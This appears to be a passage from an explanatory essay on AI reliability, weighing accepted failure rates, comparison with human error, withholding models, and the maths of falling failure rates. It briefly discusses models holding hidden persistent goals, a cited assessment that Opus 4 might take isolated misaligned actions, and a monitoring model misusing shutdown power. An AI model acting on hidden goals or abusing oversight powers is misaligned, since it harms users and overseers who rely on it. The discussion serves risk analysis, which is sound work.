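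A hidden goal would be the worst source of shared failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to misbehave in five separate conversations, and the model misbehaves in 1 conversation in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five conversations go wrong is one in a quadrillion. If one model in 1,000 has a persistent goal that makes it misbehave in all five, the chance is one in 1,000. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 probably had no stable dangerous goals is therefore partly a claim that its failures are unrelated. The company acknowledged that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated situations. It considered its evidence more reassuring about harm that needs long, reliable execution than about harm from a single action.

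Additional safeguards can also introduce new failures. According to a comment on *godzilla strategies*, more safeguards reduce the risk only if they don't themselves increase the chance of failure. For example, a monitoring model that can shut down other systems might itself misuse that power.

### Accepting a rate, comparing it with people or withholding the model

Some people think developers should accept some rate of AI failure and manage it as other industries do. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who has argued for adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields, including long specifications with "acceptable error tolerances". Supporters can point out that IEC 61508 assumes zero risk is unattainable, and that nobody would fly if regulators demanded proof that aircraft never crash. One commenter adds that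 if 99.9% of AI agents are aligned, the task becomes building reliable systems from unreliable parts, which engineers know how to do.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that high-reliability engineering requires engineers to know what a system should do in every situation that matters, and to understand it well enough to predict what it will do. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track might be 10% reliable, or useless, at high speed in cold rain. The argument is strongest for future systems that would operate far outside any test conditions, and less persuasive for narrow uses of current models, which developers can test under nearly the conditions of use.

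Another approach is to release a model if it fails less often than the people who now do the work. This compares the model with a real alternative, whereas requiring perfection would leave the work to people who fail more often. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* estimates that human drivers crash about once in 100,000 miles and that self-driving cars have reached roughly the same range.

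Comparing AI's failure rate with people's can be misleading in two ways. AI is cheap enough to use much more, so if agents fail a tenth as often as people but do 100 times as much work, there will be ten times as many failures. Copies of a model can also fail all at once. Ten thousand clerks who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake on any day will make about one a day in total. Ten thousand copies of a model with a shared flaw that appears on one day in 10,000 will average the same number of mistakes, but they will all fail on the same day about once in 27 years, and an organization that copes easily with one mistake a day might not survive that.

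The human rate may also be unknown. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by flight crews or maintenance workers. It asks instead whether they can reasonably be expected to notice a problem and deal with it in time. For the most serious AI risks, there may be no human equivalent to compare with.

The most cautious position is that developers should withhold a model unless they can show that its failure rate is tolerable. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that society will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology, and that a method that works in most situations "will surely fail" because AI will eventually encounter every situation. A perfect record so far is necessary but not sufficient. The case for withholding a model is strongest for irreversible failures, since a developer cannot learn from the first one and try again. Nuclear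 regulation already puts the burden of proof on the operator, who gets very little credit for a computer-based system without evidence.

Withholding a model denies people its benefits, and a competitor may release something worse instead. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, and note that developers are less likely to accept a higher tax. Withholding the model entirely is the highest tax. It may be more realistic for the developer to release the model only for uses where it can show a tolerable failure rate. For example, the database agent could start with permission to read data but not to delete or publish it.

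### If the rate is still falling

These positions change if the misbehavior rate is still falling slowly and has not reached a floor. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million requests after a year of use and correction, and handles a billion requests a day. If the rate stays there, the model will misbehave 3.65 million times over the next ten years. If the rate falls in inverse proportion to the model's time in use, it will misbehave about 875,000 times, and by the end there will be 91 failures a day instead of 1,000. This assumes that the developer keeps correcting the same model, which AI companies rarely do for so long.

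Someone willing to accept a rate of minor failures would welcome a drop from 1,000 failures a day to 91, but it probably wouldn't change their decision, since they already found 1,000 tolerable. If the rate won't fall any further with the current training method, the developer should put more effort into limiting harm and detecting failures, or into finding a different method.

If the model's failure rate declines slowly toward zero, it will eventually fall below any fixed human rate above zero. In that case, if people fail a tenth as often as the model does now, the model's total use and correction will have to grow tenfold before it matches them. If the model's failure rate has a floor above the human rate, the model will never match people by the present method.

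Whether the failure rate has a floor or declines slowly matters least for catastrophes. If one misbehavior in a million is catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years is 97% with a floor and 58% with a slow decline. Releasing the model more gradually would not necessarily help. Under the 1/t law, the expected number of failures before the rate falls tenfold is the same whether the necessary requests arrive over ten years or a hundred. In this example, we would expect about 840,000 failures of all kinds, including an average of 0.84 catastrophes. A slower release gives people more time to respond to each failure, but only finding failures in tests, where they do no harm, reduces the number that happen in use.

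If the failure rate is falling slowly, supporters of withholding the model therefore have a reason to keep testing and correcting it, because it could eventually meet their standard. The decline is not a reason to release it early and let users find its catastrophic failures. If the rate could never fall to a tolerable level, more of the same testing would not be enough, and the developer would have to change the method or restrict what the model can do.

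A developer will seldom know whether its model's failure rate will keep falling or level off, since the two curves can look the same for years. A safety case that relies on future improvement could be wrong if the rate has already reached its floor. A case based on the current upper bound on the rate avoids this problem as long as the model and its use stay the same.
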